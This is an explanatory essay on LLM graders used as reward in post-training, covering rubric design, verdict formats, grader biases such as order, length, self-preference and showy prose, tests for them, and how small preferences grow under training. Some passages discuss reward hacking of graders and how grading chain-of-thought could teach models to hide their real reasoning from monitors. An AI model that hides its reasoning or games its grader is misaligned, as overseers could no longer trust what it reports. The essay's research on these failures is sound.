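Criteria with negative weights are easy to get backwards. One rubric in *Rubrics as Rewards* has a Pitfall line, weighted −1, that begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". An answer that leaves out the risks meets this criterion and loses a point, as intended. Another rubric has a line, also weighted −1, that says the answer must not make a certain mistake about solubility. A grader that reads this line literally will take a point from every answer that avoids the mistake.

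When training with separate verdicts, Gunjal and colleagues gave every Pitfall a positive weight of 0.9, assuming each line described something a good answer avoids. That corrects the solubility line but makes the medical one reward an omission. Removing all the Pitfall criteria in a later test left the policy's score at 37.2%. The researchers suggest that useful pitfalls are hard for a model to anticipate, and inconsistent wording may have contributed.

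Other projects give more explicit instructions. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a study of coding agents, requires a negative criterion to name an observable fault, not the absence of something desirable. The criterion must also use a scale on which 5 always means the fault is severe. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), also about agents, the grader can answer that a criterion does not apply, and must quote the offending action word for word when it finds a violation. Requiring similar quotations for a style criterion would show developers which words led to the grader's judgment.

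There is little evidence on whether weighting the criteria helps. In the same series of tests by Gunjal and colleagues, a rubric without the importance labels scored 38.8%, slightly above the full version's 37.2%, while a rubric with only the criteria labelled Essential scored 34.9%. The extra criteria seem to have mattered more than the importance labels.

Requirements such as the limit of 50 words need no grader. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, split each prompt's requirements before training began. GPT-5 read only the prompt and wrote a weighted rubric. Another model picked out anything a program could check, such as length or required words, and wrote the code to check it. During training, a grader marked each rubric line "yes", "part" or "no", worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and separately gave the answer an overall score out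 of ten, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For prompts with checkable requirements, they combined the parts like this:

> reward = (rubric score + program score + α · overall score) / (2 + α)

The program score is the share of checks that the answer passes, and α sets the weight of the overall score. When there are no checkable requirements, the formula omits the program score and the divisor becomes 1 + α.

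The plain answer about the shirt has 48 words and the lively one has 54. Suppose the grader that favors energetic prose gives them overall scores of 7 and 8. With α at 1, the plain answer gets (0.77 + 1 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.82 and the lively one gets (0.85 + 0 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.55. If the user had set no limit, the lively answer would have scored higher, 0.82 to 0.73. A single program check can count for as much as the whole rubric, which is fair if the user cares about the limit but excessive if the number was only a rough guide.

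Weng and colleagues tested the parts separately. The ranking column below shows how well each reward picked out better answers on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test mentioned earlier. The other columns show how a seven-billion-parameter policy scored after training on each reward. IFEval tests how well a model follows explicit instructions, and WritingBench tests how well it writes.

| Reward | Ranking | IFEval | WritingBench |
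|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Overall score only | 80.0 | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 77.0 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 84.7 | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and programs | 85.1 | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The program checks helped most on IFEval, as expected. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, also cites work in which combining rewards from programs and rubrics did better than using either alone. More surprisingly, the overall score ranked existing answers better than the rubric did, but the model trained with it wrote worse than the one trained with the rubric.

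The overall score also leaves the most room for a grader's taste. Weng and colleagues steadily reduced the score's weight during training because they expected a general impression to be most useful early on. This should also limit the influence of taste late in training, although they did not test other schedules or look for that effect.

### Finer verdicts, reasons and repeated grading

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the instructions more directly in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They changed how the grader reported its verdicts and kept the rest of the training the same. They used GRPO to train two small policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on the medical and science rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues. The grader was either the small Qwen2.5-3B or the more capable gpt-oss-20b. The larger gpt-oss-120b then scored the finished policies on four tests, two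 for each subject, which gave 16 comparisons for each change to the instructions.

The researchers started from a common setup in which the grader assesses one criterion per call and writes an explanation before answering true or false. They used two measures of how much GRPO could learn from the resulting rewards. The tie rate is the share of rollout pairs in a group that have equal rewards. The uniform-group rate is the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. If six of eight rollouts score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs tie, so the tie rate is 53.6%, but the group is not uniform.

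Scoring each criterion from 0 to 10 reduced the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, grader and subject. It also produced the better policy in ten of 16 comparisons, seven of eight with gpt-oss-20b as the grader and three of eight with the small grader. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the case for finer scores is reasonable for a capable grader and weak otherwise.

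Having the small grader give its verdict before its explanation also produced the best policy, or a tie for the best, in all eight comparisons. On one science test, the score of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy rose from 0.302 to 0.346. With gpt-oss-20b there was no clear pattern. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak grader, when it has to explain first, writes a mistaken explanation and then follows it. Bai and colleagues had a related problem in 2022, when written reasoning made their grader overconfident.

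An explanation written after the verdict can't have influenced it, since the model writes from left to right. If a grader that explains its verdict afterwards does better than one that gives no explanation, the difference must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. OpenAI's output format lists the score before the reasoning steps, although the documentation describes the steps as space for working out the score. If a grader fills in the fields in that order and doesn't reason separately beforehand, its stated reasons are justifications after the fact, and so are poor evidence of whether a style feature affected the score.

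With eight rollouts and an average of 7.5 criteria, grading each criterion separately takes 60 calls per prompt, while grading the whole rubric at once takes eight. But grading the whole rubric at once produced the better policy in only six of Zhang and colleagues' 16 comparisons. In the worst case, it raised the share of uniform groups from 2.6% to 33.8%. It also made the small grader more lenient, especially towards criteria in the early and middle parts of the list, so moving a line on tone from the end of a rubric to the start could make that line easier to satisfy.

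Developers can also grade the same rollout several times, or with several models, and average the scores. Like the agreement check on preference pairs, this does not remove a stable preference. If a grader's scores vary at random by about one point and it favours bold labels by 0.3, averaging three calls reduces the random variation to about 0.6 but leaves the 0.3 unchanged, so the preference becomes larger relative to the random variation. Graders from different developers may have preferences that partly cancel, but this needs testing because many models have learned from similar text.

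More accurate verdicts did not reliably produce better policies. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with the combined verdicts of three stronger models. With gpt-oss-20b, grading from 0 to 10 was less accurate than grading true or false in all four settings, but it usually trained the better policy. The comparison is imperfect because the true-or-false grader had to match a majority vote, while the 0-to-10 grader had to come close to an average score. The reference verdicts also came from models rather than people, and one of those models scored the finished policies.

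Fewer ties did not guarantee a better policy either. When gpt-oss-20b graded the 1.7-billion-parameter policy's medical answers without any explanation, 38.8% of groups were uniform, compared with 6.2% when it wrote an explanation first. The trained policies scored almost the same, at 0.323 and 0.321 on one medical test and 0.262 and 0.261 on the other. These results, and those for the overall score, which ranked answers well but trained a policy that wrote poorly, suggest that developers have to train with a grader's format before choosing it, because the grader's accuracy alone is not enough to go on. The tests measured medical and scientific content, so they don't show which format best keeps a grader's style preferences out of the policy.

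### What the grader is shown

Anything in the grader's prompt can affect its verdict. *When the Critic Falls Behind* tells its grader not to guess whether the agent's run succeeded, because that guess could bias its judgement of each step. A confident closing line might similarly bias a chat grader.

The most important decision is whether to show the grader the chain of thought, the working that many models write before they answer. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI states that its automated graders do not see it. Developers read this text to catch misbehaviour, and a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good could learn to leave out its real reasons. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that some training runs broke the company's rule against grading the chain of thought. OpenAI found no clear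 loss in its ability to monitor the affected models, though it could not rule out effects harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis.

Anthropic had a similar problem. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function in the training of Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. A developer's description of what its graders see therefore describes what the developer intended, which may not match every training run.

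The style of the chain of thought can still change when the grader doesn't see it, because GRPO reinforces both a well-scored answer and the reasoning before it, including any verbal habits in that reasoning. A grader that sees only the answer also can't credit careful work that the answer doesn't show, so it has to rely more on how the answer reads.

### Graders that select for personality

In most of these designs, any effect on tone is a by-product, but some developers use graders to change tone on purpose. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) explains how the company did this for Claude 3, the first of its models to receive what it calls character training. Researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person, such as "I like to try to see things from many different perspectives". Claude generated user messages relevant to a trait, including questions about values and about Claude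 itself. It then read the traits, wrote several responses to each message and ranked them by how well they fitted its character. Anthropic trained a reward model on the rankings.

The RLHF Book's lecture on character training quotes an account that describes the method as Constitutional AI without any human data, although Anthropic's researchers wrote the traits and closely checked how each one changed the model's behaviour.

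Here the policy and the grader are the same model, and every candidate response already aims to show the trait. The ranking therefore favors the responses that show it most visibly. Curiosity can appear as a good follow-up question or as an exclamation about how fascinating the topic is, and the exclamation is much easier to produce. Anthropic published neither the ranking prompt nor any measurements of style, so it is unknown whether this happened with Claude 3. The company was aware of a related danger. It said that many people found Claude 3 more engaging but that this had not been the main goal, and it called an excessive desire to be engaging an undesirable trait.

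Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of character training in *Open Character Training*. They gave three open models 11 different personas, including a humorous one, a deeply caring one and a malevolent one. Like Anthropic's method, theirs uses written traits, but no grader chooses between answers. According to the newsletter Interconnects, GLM-4.5-Air read a persona's description and wrote answers in character, which served as the chosen answers for DPO. The unmodified student model wrote the rejected answers, according to *Character training side effects*, a later study of the same method. A further stage fine-tuned the student on introspective text about its character.

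A new habit of style in the student would probably come from the model that wrote the chosen answers, as with the Olmo 3 pairs labelled by model size. Interconnects also points out that the traits in *Open Character Training* begin "I am…", while Anthropic's earlier principles for preference data begin "Choose the response that is…". A writer can follow an "I am" statement directly, but a "choose" statement only makes sense to a grader. Claude 3's traits served as instructions for both writing and grading.

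The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published a fuller set of instructions in its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). For open-ended requests, Kimi K2 compared its own answers in pairs, using a rubric of broad values and strict rules. The values include clarity, relevance, objectivity and, again, being engaging in conversation. One strict rule forbids opening an answer with a compliment to the user or the question. Another forbids self-justification, meaning any sentence that explains why the answer is good or how well it meets the request.

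These rules are easy for a grader to apply because they describe particular sentences, but they leave a lot uncovered. The lively answer about the shirt opens with sympathy rather than praise and contains no self-congratulation, so it breaks neither rule. The grader could still choose it based on the broad value of engagement.

The report also warns that the rubric may favour answers that sound confident even when a question is ambiguous or a matter of opinion. Moonshot AI says this is because the strict rules penalise disclaimers and hedging, and the rubric rewards a single, direct recommendation. A grader following it might well mark down the plain answer for adding that the treatment may not work on an old stain, although a user with an old stain would want to know that.

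## Testing what a grader prefers before training with it

Words such as "engaging" are open to interpretation, so a developer can only find out how a particular grader applies them by collecting its verdicts. A few thousand calls before training are enough for a useful test. A careful developer first measures how often the grader agrees with people, then checks whether the order of the answers affects its verdicts, whether it can distinguish sensible answers from nonsense, and which style features it favours. Style comes last because a grader that always picks the first answer has no layout preference to measure.

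### Agreement with people

The developer collects pairs of answers on which people have already stated a preference and has the grader compare each pair without seeing their choices. The agreement rate p is the number of matching choices divided by the number of pairs, n. Guessing gives 50%, and the margin of error is roughly:

> margin = 1.96 · √(p · (1 − p) / n)

At 73% agreement, 100 pairs leave a margin of nearly 9 points and 2,480 pairs leave 1.7.

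*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on fiction, which has no answer key. Its 2,480 pairs of stories came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum whose users write stories from prompts and vote on them. The story with more votes counts as the readers' choice. The researchers dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs with close vote counts. They kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later, so that it could not have won just by being visible for longer.

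| Grader | Agreement with readers |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Small models that Fein and colleagues trained on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum reached 78% agreement. Training one of them to write out its reasoning before judging lowered its agreement to 72%.

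A grader can reach a high agreement rate by using a shortcut, such as picking the longer story. In one set of story pairs, the longer story won 65% of the time before the pairs were balanced for length. Always picking the longer story would have scored 65% on those pairs, but would score about 50% on the balanced ones. A reward model trained without the balancing did learn to prefer the longer story in most cases.

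Agreement on one kind of text also may not carry over to another. Fein and colleagues tested their best reward model on five other sets of writing comparisons, made up largely of model-written text. It scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four. In a separate study, they generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and used the reward model to pick out the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Crowdworkers preferred the highest-scoring story 56% of the time. A policy's rollouts are also model-written, so a developer learns most from human preferences on the policy's own answers.

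### Swapping the order

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators*, found that graders can favour one position whatever the answers contain. To measure this, the developer shows each pair twice, with the answers swapped. Suppose a grader gives the plain answer about the wine stain a probability of 0.70 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second:

> preference for the plain answer = (0.70 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.55
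>
> order effect = 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30

The grader slightly prefers the plain answer, but the order of the two answers affects its choice much more. In a single comparison, the plain answer would win if it were shown first and lose if it were shown second. Averaging the effect of order over many pairs shows which position the grader favours and how strongly.

Developers should report both numbers, because the average alone can hide the fact that a grader isn't comparing the answers. A grader that always chooses the first answer averages exactly 0.5 on every pair across the two orders, so it appears unbiased. This problem doesn't arise when a grader scores one answer at a time, because the answers have no order.

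### A check on ruined text

A grader may pass both tests and still not respond to the quality its instructions name. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, checked for this by pairing short stories with damaged copies. Their graders were seven checkpoints from two families of open 7-billion-parameter models. Four were from Ai2's OLMo-2 family (the base model and the checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of RL on checkable tasks). The other three were Zephyr's base model, Mistral-7B, and its SFT and DPO checkpoints.

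Base models can't follow instructions, so the researchers showed every grader two stories followed by the unfinished sentence "The more creative response is Response". They compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, with each pair of stories shown in both orders. A second version of the test replaced "creative" with "better".

The test used six intact stories for each of ten prompts. Each story was paired with three worse alternatives: the same words in random order, the first sentence alone, and a story written for a different prompt. Only the 60 pairs with scrambled words decided whether a grader passed. It had to prefer the intact story in at least 80% of them, and the lower end of a 95% confidence interval had to be above 50%. The second condition guards against small samples. With 60 pairs, a score of exactly 80% gives an interval from about 68% to 88%, so the grader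 passes. With only ten pairs, the same score gives an interval from 49% to 94%, and the grader would fail.

| Grader | Prefers the intact story as "better" | Prefers the intact story as "more creative" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | 98% | 40% |

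Every grader passed when asked which text was "better", but every trained grader failed when asked which was more "creative". OLMo-2's trained checkpoints and Zephyr's DPO checkpoint mostly answered "A" whichever text came first. Zephyr's SFT checkpoint preferred the scrambled words 87% of the time. It put 99% of its probability on the two answer letters, so the answer format was not the problem. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that this checkpoint treats "creative" as meaning "unusual", which would favor scrambled text.

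Putting the question into each model's normal chat format did not help the two SFT graders. The researchers also found that a bug in their code had produced "The more better response" throughout. They reran the check on the SFT graders with correct grammar, and both passed again.

Every grader nearly always preferred a full story to its first sentence. But when asked which of two stories was better, the graders chose the one written for the prompt over one written for a different prompt only 50% to 70% of the time. A small grader that passes the scrambling test may therefore still reward a fluent answer to the wrong question.

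### Matched pairs

After these checks, the developer can test for a taste in style. A matched pair contains the same answer twice, with one style feature changed. For bold labels, the developer could take 400 plain answers, add labels to a copy of each without changing the advice, and show every pair to the grader in both orders. If the grader prefers the labelled copy in 232 pairs, its rate is 58%, with a margin of about 5 points. The developer then shows the same pairs to people. If they choose the labelled copy 47% of the time, the grader's excess preference is:

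> 58% − 47% = 11 points

The human preference rate matters because readers may find labels useful, in which case a grader that also prefers them is working as intended. Detecting a small preference takes a large sample, and a developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting a 55% preference needs about 800 pairs.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. The researchers made pairs of answers in which one answer exaggerated a single feature. Models that stand in for human raters preferred the exaggerated answer in more than 60% of cases, and their preferences differed from people's about 40% of the time. On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with human preference labels (−0.12) and moderately positively with labels from a strong reward model (+0.36).

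Those averages cover five different features, so they can't replace testing how the grader a developer plans to use responds to a specific feature. If a language model adds the jargon to one version in each pair, it may also smooth the sentences, and the grader might be reacting to the smoothing. A developer can guard against this by having the same model paraphrase the plain version too.

Where matched pairs aren't available, a regression on ordinary pairs can estimate a preference while holding other measured features fixed. Nik Khah and Bahreini used this method to estimate their graders' preference for length, and the results depended on the wording of the question. In the table, a positive number means the grader favours longer stories. If the regression uses natural logarithms of length, a value of 0.1 means that a story twice as long as its rival is about 7 percentage points more likely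 to win.

| Grader | Length effect, "more creative" | Length effect, "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | +0.005 | −0.069 |
| OLMo-2 final | +0.108 | −0.158 |
| Zephyr base | +0.121 | +0.071 |
| Zephyr DPO | +0.202 | +0.175 |

The trained OLMo-2 grader favoured longer stories when asked about creativity and shorter ones when asked about quality. This may be partly because the researchers stopped every story at 220 tokens, which left some of the longest ending in mid-sentence. Under "creative", the average disagreement between the two orders also rose between the base and final checkpoints, from 0.15 to 0.37 in OLMo-2 and from 0.15 to 0.21 in Zephyr. A developer who changes one word of a grader's instructions should therefore repeat these tests.

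### A grader's own text and familiar text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) also found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that graders tend to prefer their own writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* a similar preference for models related to the grader by ancestry or training data. Both preferences matter in training because the grader and the policy are often the same model or closely related.

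A grader does not need to recognise its relatives to favour them. Language models assign a probability to each token of a text, so it is possible to calculate how surprising a text is to a given model:

> surprise = −(1/n) · Σ log P(each token, given the text before it)

Here n is the number of tokens, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An average surprise of 1.9 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 15% per token. A model's own writing usually has low average surprise under that model, because it sampled each token from its own probabilities. Models with similar training have similar probabilities, so the surprise is also low when one scores another's writing. A grader that chose answers only for their predictability would therefore choose its own most often, then those of similarly trained models, and those of differently trained models least often.

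*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) suggests that graders prefer their own answers because the text is familiar to them. Compared with human raters, the graders in the study gave higher scores to text they could easily predict, whether or not they had written it. A fair test of self-preference therefore compares a grader's own answers with other models' answers that it can predict equally well. If the preference disappears, familiarity was the likely cause.

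Replacing the grader with a model from another company should reduce the grader's preference for its own text. It may do much less about a preference for familiar text, which other companies' models may share. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) found that a grader of creative writing preferred a style typical of AI text to the less predictable writing of people. People may share some of this preference. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Menschen mögen KI-Geschichten lieber* reports that about 2,500 adults generally rated ChatGPT's short stories above human-written ones.

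### Whether training gives graders a taste for predictable text

All of these studies tested finished models. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked whether the training that makes a model's writing more predictable also makes that model favour predictable writing when it acts as a grader. If it does, a policy could lose reward for learning to write more originally.

Their seven checkpoints each wrote 20 very short stories for each of the ten prompts, and 1,389 stories remained after the researchers dropped 11 empty ones. They measured predictability in two ways. First, they scored the stories with the other family's base model to see whether the writing had become more predictable to a model outside the family. Second, they took each story's surprise under its own family's fully trained model and subtracted its surprise under that family's base model. A negative result means that training made that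 kind of text more predictable to the family's model.

To test the checkpoints as graders, the researchers gave each one 200 pairs of intact stories by the other family and fitted this equation:

> p = a + b · (difference in surprise) + c · (difference in log length)

Here p is the probability that the grader chooses one of the two stories, and a negative b means that the grader tends to choose the more predictable one. The last column of the table gives b for the question of which story is "better".

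| Checkpoint | Surprise of its stories to the other family | Trained model's surprise minus base model's, in nats | Lean as a grader (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 nats | +0.434 | −0.057 |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 9.2% lower | −0.121 | −0.048 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 7.0% lower | −0.567 | −0.064 |
| OLMo-2 final | 7.7% lower | −0.581 | −0.069 |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 nats | +0.243 | +0.024 |
| Zephyr SFT | 24.9% lower | −0.139 | +0.023 |
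| Zephyr DPO | 24.0% lower | −0.325 | +0.076 |

To an outside reader, nearly all of the change in the writing happened during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before any preference training. When scored by each family's own trained model, the writing became still more familiar after DPO. The order from base to SFT to DPO held for all ten prompts in both families. The ends of that scale are somewhat exaggerated because the base and final checkpoints help to score their own stories. OLMo-2's two middle checkpoints don't have that problem, and they fall in the same order.

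Some of this familiarity is with ordinary chatbot style, and it also appeared in the other family's trained model. After the researchers subtracted that shared part, about two-thirds of OLMo-2's change and a little under half of Zephyr's remained, so each family had also acquired some style of its own.

The grading hardly changed. OLMo-2's final checkpoint leans toward predictable stories by 0.012 more than its base model. The stories in an average pair differ in predictability by 0.40 nats, so the checkpoint's choices shift by about half a percentage point. Zephyr's lean changed in the opposite direction. Because ten prompts are too few to rule out a somewhat larger effect, the researchers resampled the prompts 5,000 times, refitted the base and trained graders each time, and took the 95% upper limit on the increase in the lean. The largest limit, for OLMo-2's final checkpoint, was 2.7 percentage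 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differ most in predictability.

Five points would make little difference to most rankings of finished models. In training, though, hard labels or GRPO's division by the standard deviation can enlarge a lean of that size, which is the same as the 55% lean in the earlier examples. The result is good evidence against a strong new preference for predictable text in these two families. It doesn't show that the preference is too small to matter after thousands of training steps, and the researchers themselves say only that they did not detect drift.

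The direction of any preference is also uncertain. Each pair compared stories from different stages of training, and the more predictable story usually came from the later stage. When the researchers added the difference in stage to the equation, some of OLMo-2's estimates changed sign. They therefore do not claim a preference for or against predictable text.

A cleaner test needs stories from a single checkpoint that differ in predictability but are equally good. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried three ways of getting them from Zephyr's final checkpoint. They first prompted it for stories that it would give a probability below 10%. It wrote about apocalypses and hidden rooms, but these stories were no less predictable than its usual ones.

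Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, did lower predictability, but it damaged the stories. In one story, a river appears on a map, and a paragraph later someone must have erased it. The researchers' third approach paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, but two of the four less predictable stories they read had serious breaks in logic. Neither method that lowered predictability met the minimum standard of coherence they had set in advance, so they never gave these pairs to a grader.

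The two researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing which story in each pair was more predictable, and they preferred the more predictable one in six pairs. This matters for any claim that graders penalize originality, because a lower score for less predictable text may be correct if that text is also less coherent.

The study also covers only two small families and very short fiction. No grader read stories by its own family, so the study does not test self-preference. The resampling may understate the uncertainty because it uses only ten prompts.

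### Do graders reward showy prose?

A more specific worry is that graders reward writing that looks literary at first glance. The blogger nostalgebraist described this style in "Hydrogen Jukeboxes", an essay about fiction written by DeepSeek's R1. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* explains that the essay borrows "eyeball kick" from the poet Allen Ginsberg to describe a flashy phrase that impresses immediately. In one example, a woman's shadow unspools from her feet and lies coiled under the kitchen table. Many of the phrases join something abstract to something physical, and the same few images, such as echoes, whispers and heartbeats, recur across models.

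This account describes how models write but not who rewarded them for writing that way. Astral Codex Ten suggests that people with little training rated the outputs and that the models learned easy tricks that work on such readers. A language model used as a grader could have produced the same result if it also rated those tricks highly.

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested graders more directly by asking OpenAI's models to rate short passages out of ten for literary quality. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes the tests. He began with three bare sentences in which a man walks along a rainy street and notices a surveillance camera. He then added words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and repeated the ratings many times. The models gave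 high ratings even to near-nonsense such as "corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash", and consistently rated such passages above plainer text, even with their reasoning features on. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower a model's rating of it.

Heilig tested models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has released newer ones since. The work had not been peer reviewed when The Star published its report, which gives no scores and no human ratings of the same passages. Without human ratings, we can't tell how much the models' preferences differ from readers'. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved, doubted that people are so different from the models. The versions differ in content as well as style, so they are not matched pairs. Heilig also noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", which suggested to him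 that OpenAI had trained it to recognise them. That possibility is a good reason for developers to keep their own test passages private.

LitBench gives more encouraging results. The stronger graders agreed with Reddit's readers on 70% to 73% of pairs. That would be unlikely if the graders mostly chose the fanciest prose and readers did not. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist, wordplay or surprising humour, while some losing stories were hard to finish because of confusing plots or odd diction. But votes are an imperfect measure of quality, because a joke or a well-known author can attract them.

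The two results are compatible because they concern different text. People wrote every story in LitBench, and each story had won at least ten votes, so passages like Heilig's are probably very rare in it. A scrambling check might also miss the problem, because his passages keep roughly normal sentence structure. A better check for a grader of fiction would replace the nouns and verbs in a coherent passage with grander ones until it stopped making sense, then test whether the grader still preferred the original.

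### From a grader's taste to the policy's style

A preference found in these tests may still have no effect on training. In GRPO, a feature earns an advantage only if some rollouts in a group have it and others don't. If one rollout in a thousand contains an eyeball kick, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will include one, so the grader can rarely reward it. If 30% of the policy's rollouts already contain one, about 94% of groups will include rollouts with and without one. The same grader could therefore affect one policy much more than another.

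During training, the feature also varies with content, a connection that matched pairs deliberately remove. A grader might favour ornate images in matched pairs, but if the policy's ornate stories tend to be less coherent, they would get less reward overall.

Finding the same preference in several models does not show where it came from. Heilig told AFP that graders could pass such preferences from one version of a model to the next, and he found the effect in successive versions of GPT. Inheritance through graders would explain this, but so would pretraining on the same text or human raters with the same preference. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train copies of one policy, changing only the grader.

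## Experiments that train a model against a grader

Training the same policy against different graders shows whether it learns a grader's preference. A short formula gives a first estimate of how strong this effect could become, and explains why a preference that looks negligible in tests of the grader can shape most of the policy's answers after training.

### How far a small bonus can go

Solving the equation behind DPO for the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty gives:

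> π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

As before, π₀ is the reference model and β is the weight of the penalty. Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula applies to any training that maximises reward minus β times the KL penalty, with or without DPO.

Suppose a grader adds δ to the reward of every reply with a certain style feature, such as an opening compliment. The odds of the feature are the total probability of the replies that have it divided by the total probability of the replies that don't. Z cancels, and if the two groups of replies are otherwise equally good, this remains:

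> new odds = old odds · exp(δ / β)

If the reference model uses the feature in 2% of its answers, the old odds are 0.02 / 0.98, or 0.0204. With δ at 0.1 and β at 0.05, the multiplier is exp(2), or 7.4, so the new odds are 0.151 and the feature appears in 13% of answers. A weaker KL penalty has a dramatic effect:

| β | Multiplier, with δ = 0.1 | Share of answers with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 5% |
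| 0.05 | 7.4 | 13% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 75% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 99.8% |

Only the ratio of δ to β matters, so one project's β means little to another project with a different reward scale.

The formula also shows how a grader's slight preference for decoration could have a large effect on a policy. If the grader puts 55% of its probability on the decorated reply, as the earlier one did, the Bradley-Terry model gives that reply a reward lead of 0.2. At a β of 0.1, the multiplier is again 7.4, which is the grader's odds (55 to 45) raised to the tenth power. If a policy decorated 30% of its replies before training, the optimal policy for this grader would decorate 76%.

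Real training departs from the formula in several ways, some of which weaken the effect and others strengthen it. The formula describes training that runs until the policy can't improve, but developers usually stop earlier. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a developer's report on a model for Indian languages, describes RL against a grader. The developers kept the checkpoint from step 20 to limit drift, although other checkpoints scored higher with the grader.

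Some runs, including those of Liu and colleagues, have no KL penalty. Without the penalty, the formula would put all the probability on the highest-scoring answers. In practice, the clip on each update, the number of steps and the choice of checkpoint limit how much the model changes.

Training in rounds can weaken the penalty too. If developers replace the reference model with the latest policy after each round, the penalty returns to zero but the increase in the feature remains. With δ at 0.1 and β at 0.05, three complete rounds would take the feature from 2% to 13%, then 53%, then 89%.

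A rollout's reward may also depend on which other rollouts it is compared with. In the Indian-language project, the grader compared each of 16 rollouts with its two neighbours in a ring and had to pick a winner every time. This takes 16 calls instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair, and it guarantees that every group has some differences in reward. But if the 16 rollouts are nearly equal in substance, a slight preference for a style may decide many of the winners.

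The formula also treats each reply separately, which a neural network can't do, so training that makes compliments more likely on career questions will probably make them more likely on laundry questions too, even if the grader never rewards them there. A phrase too rare to appear in the rollouts gets no bonus.

### A small grader in place of a strong one

A policy's reward can rise because its answers are improving or because it is exploiting the grader's mistakes. To distinguish the two, Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, treated gpt-oss-120b as the "gold standard" and had it score about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, used these as graders in RL, and had gpt-oss-120b score the resulting policies on 1,000 new prompts.

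Some of the small graders gave a score immediately, while others reasoned before scoring. The reasoning graders first learned to imitate the gold-standard grader's written reasoning, then trained with RL on a reward that fell with the square of their error. A score three points off received a reward of 0.89 out of 1, and an unreadable score received −1.

Each grader then trained three policies of four to eight billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. Nearly every policy eventually scored close to the maximum with the grader that trained it, but the gold-standard grader's scores varied much more. The table gives each grader's agreement with the gold standard on a fixed set of answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

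| Grader used in training | Agreement | Gold-standard scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold standard | 89.7 | failed to stay high |
| 8B, reasoning learned by RL alone | 86.0 | failed to stay high |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 85.9 | rose to a very high level |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 89.3 | rose to a very high level |

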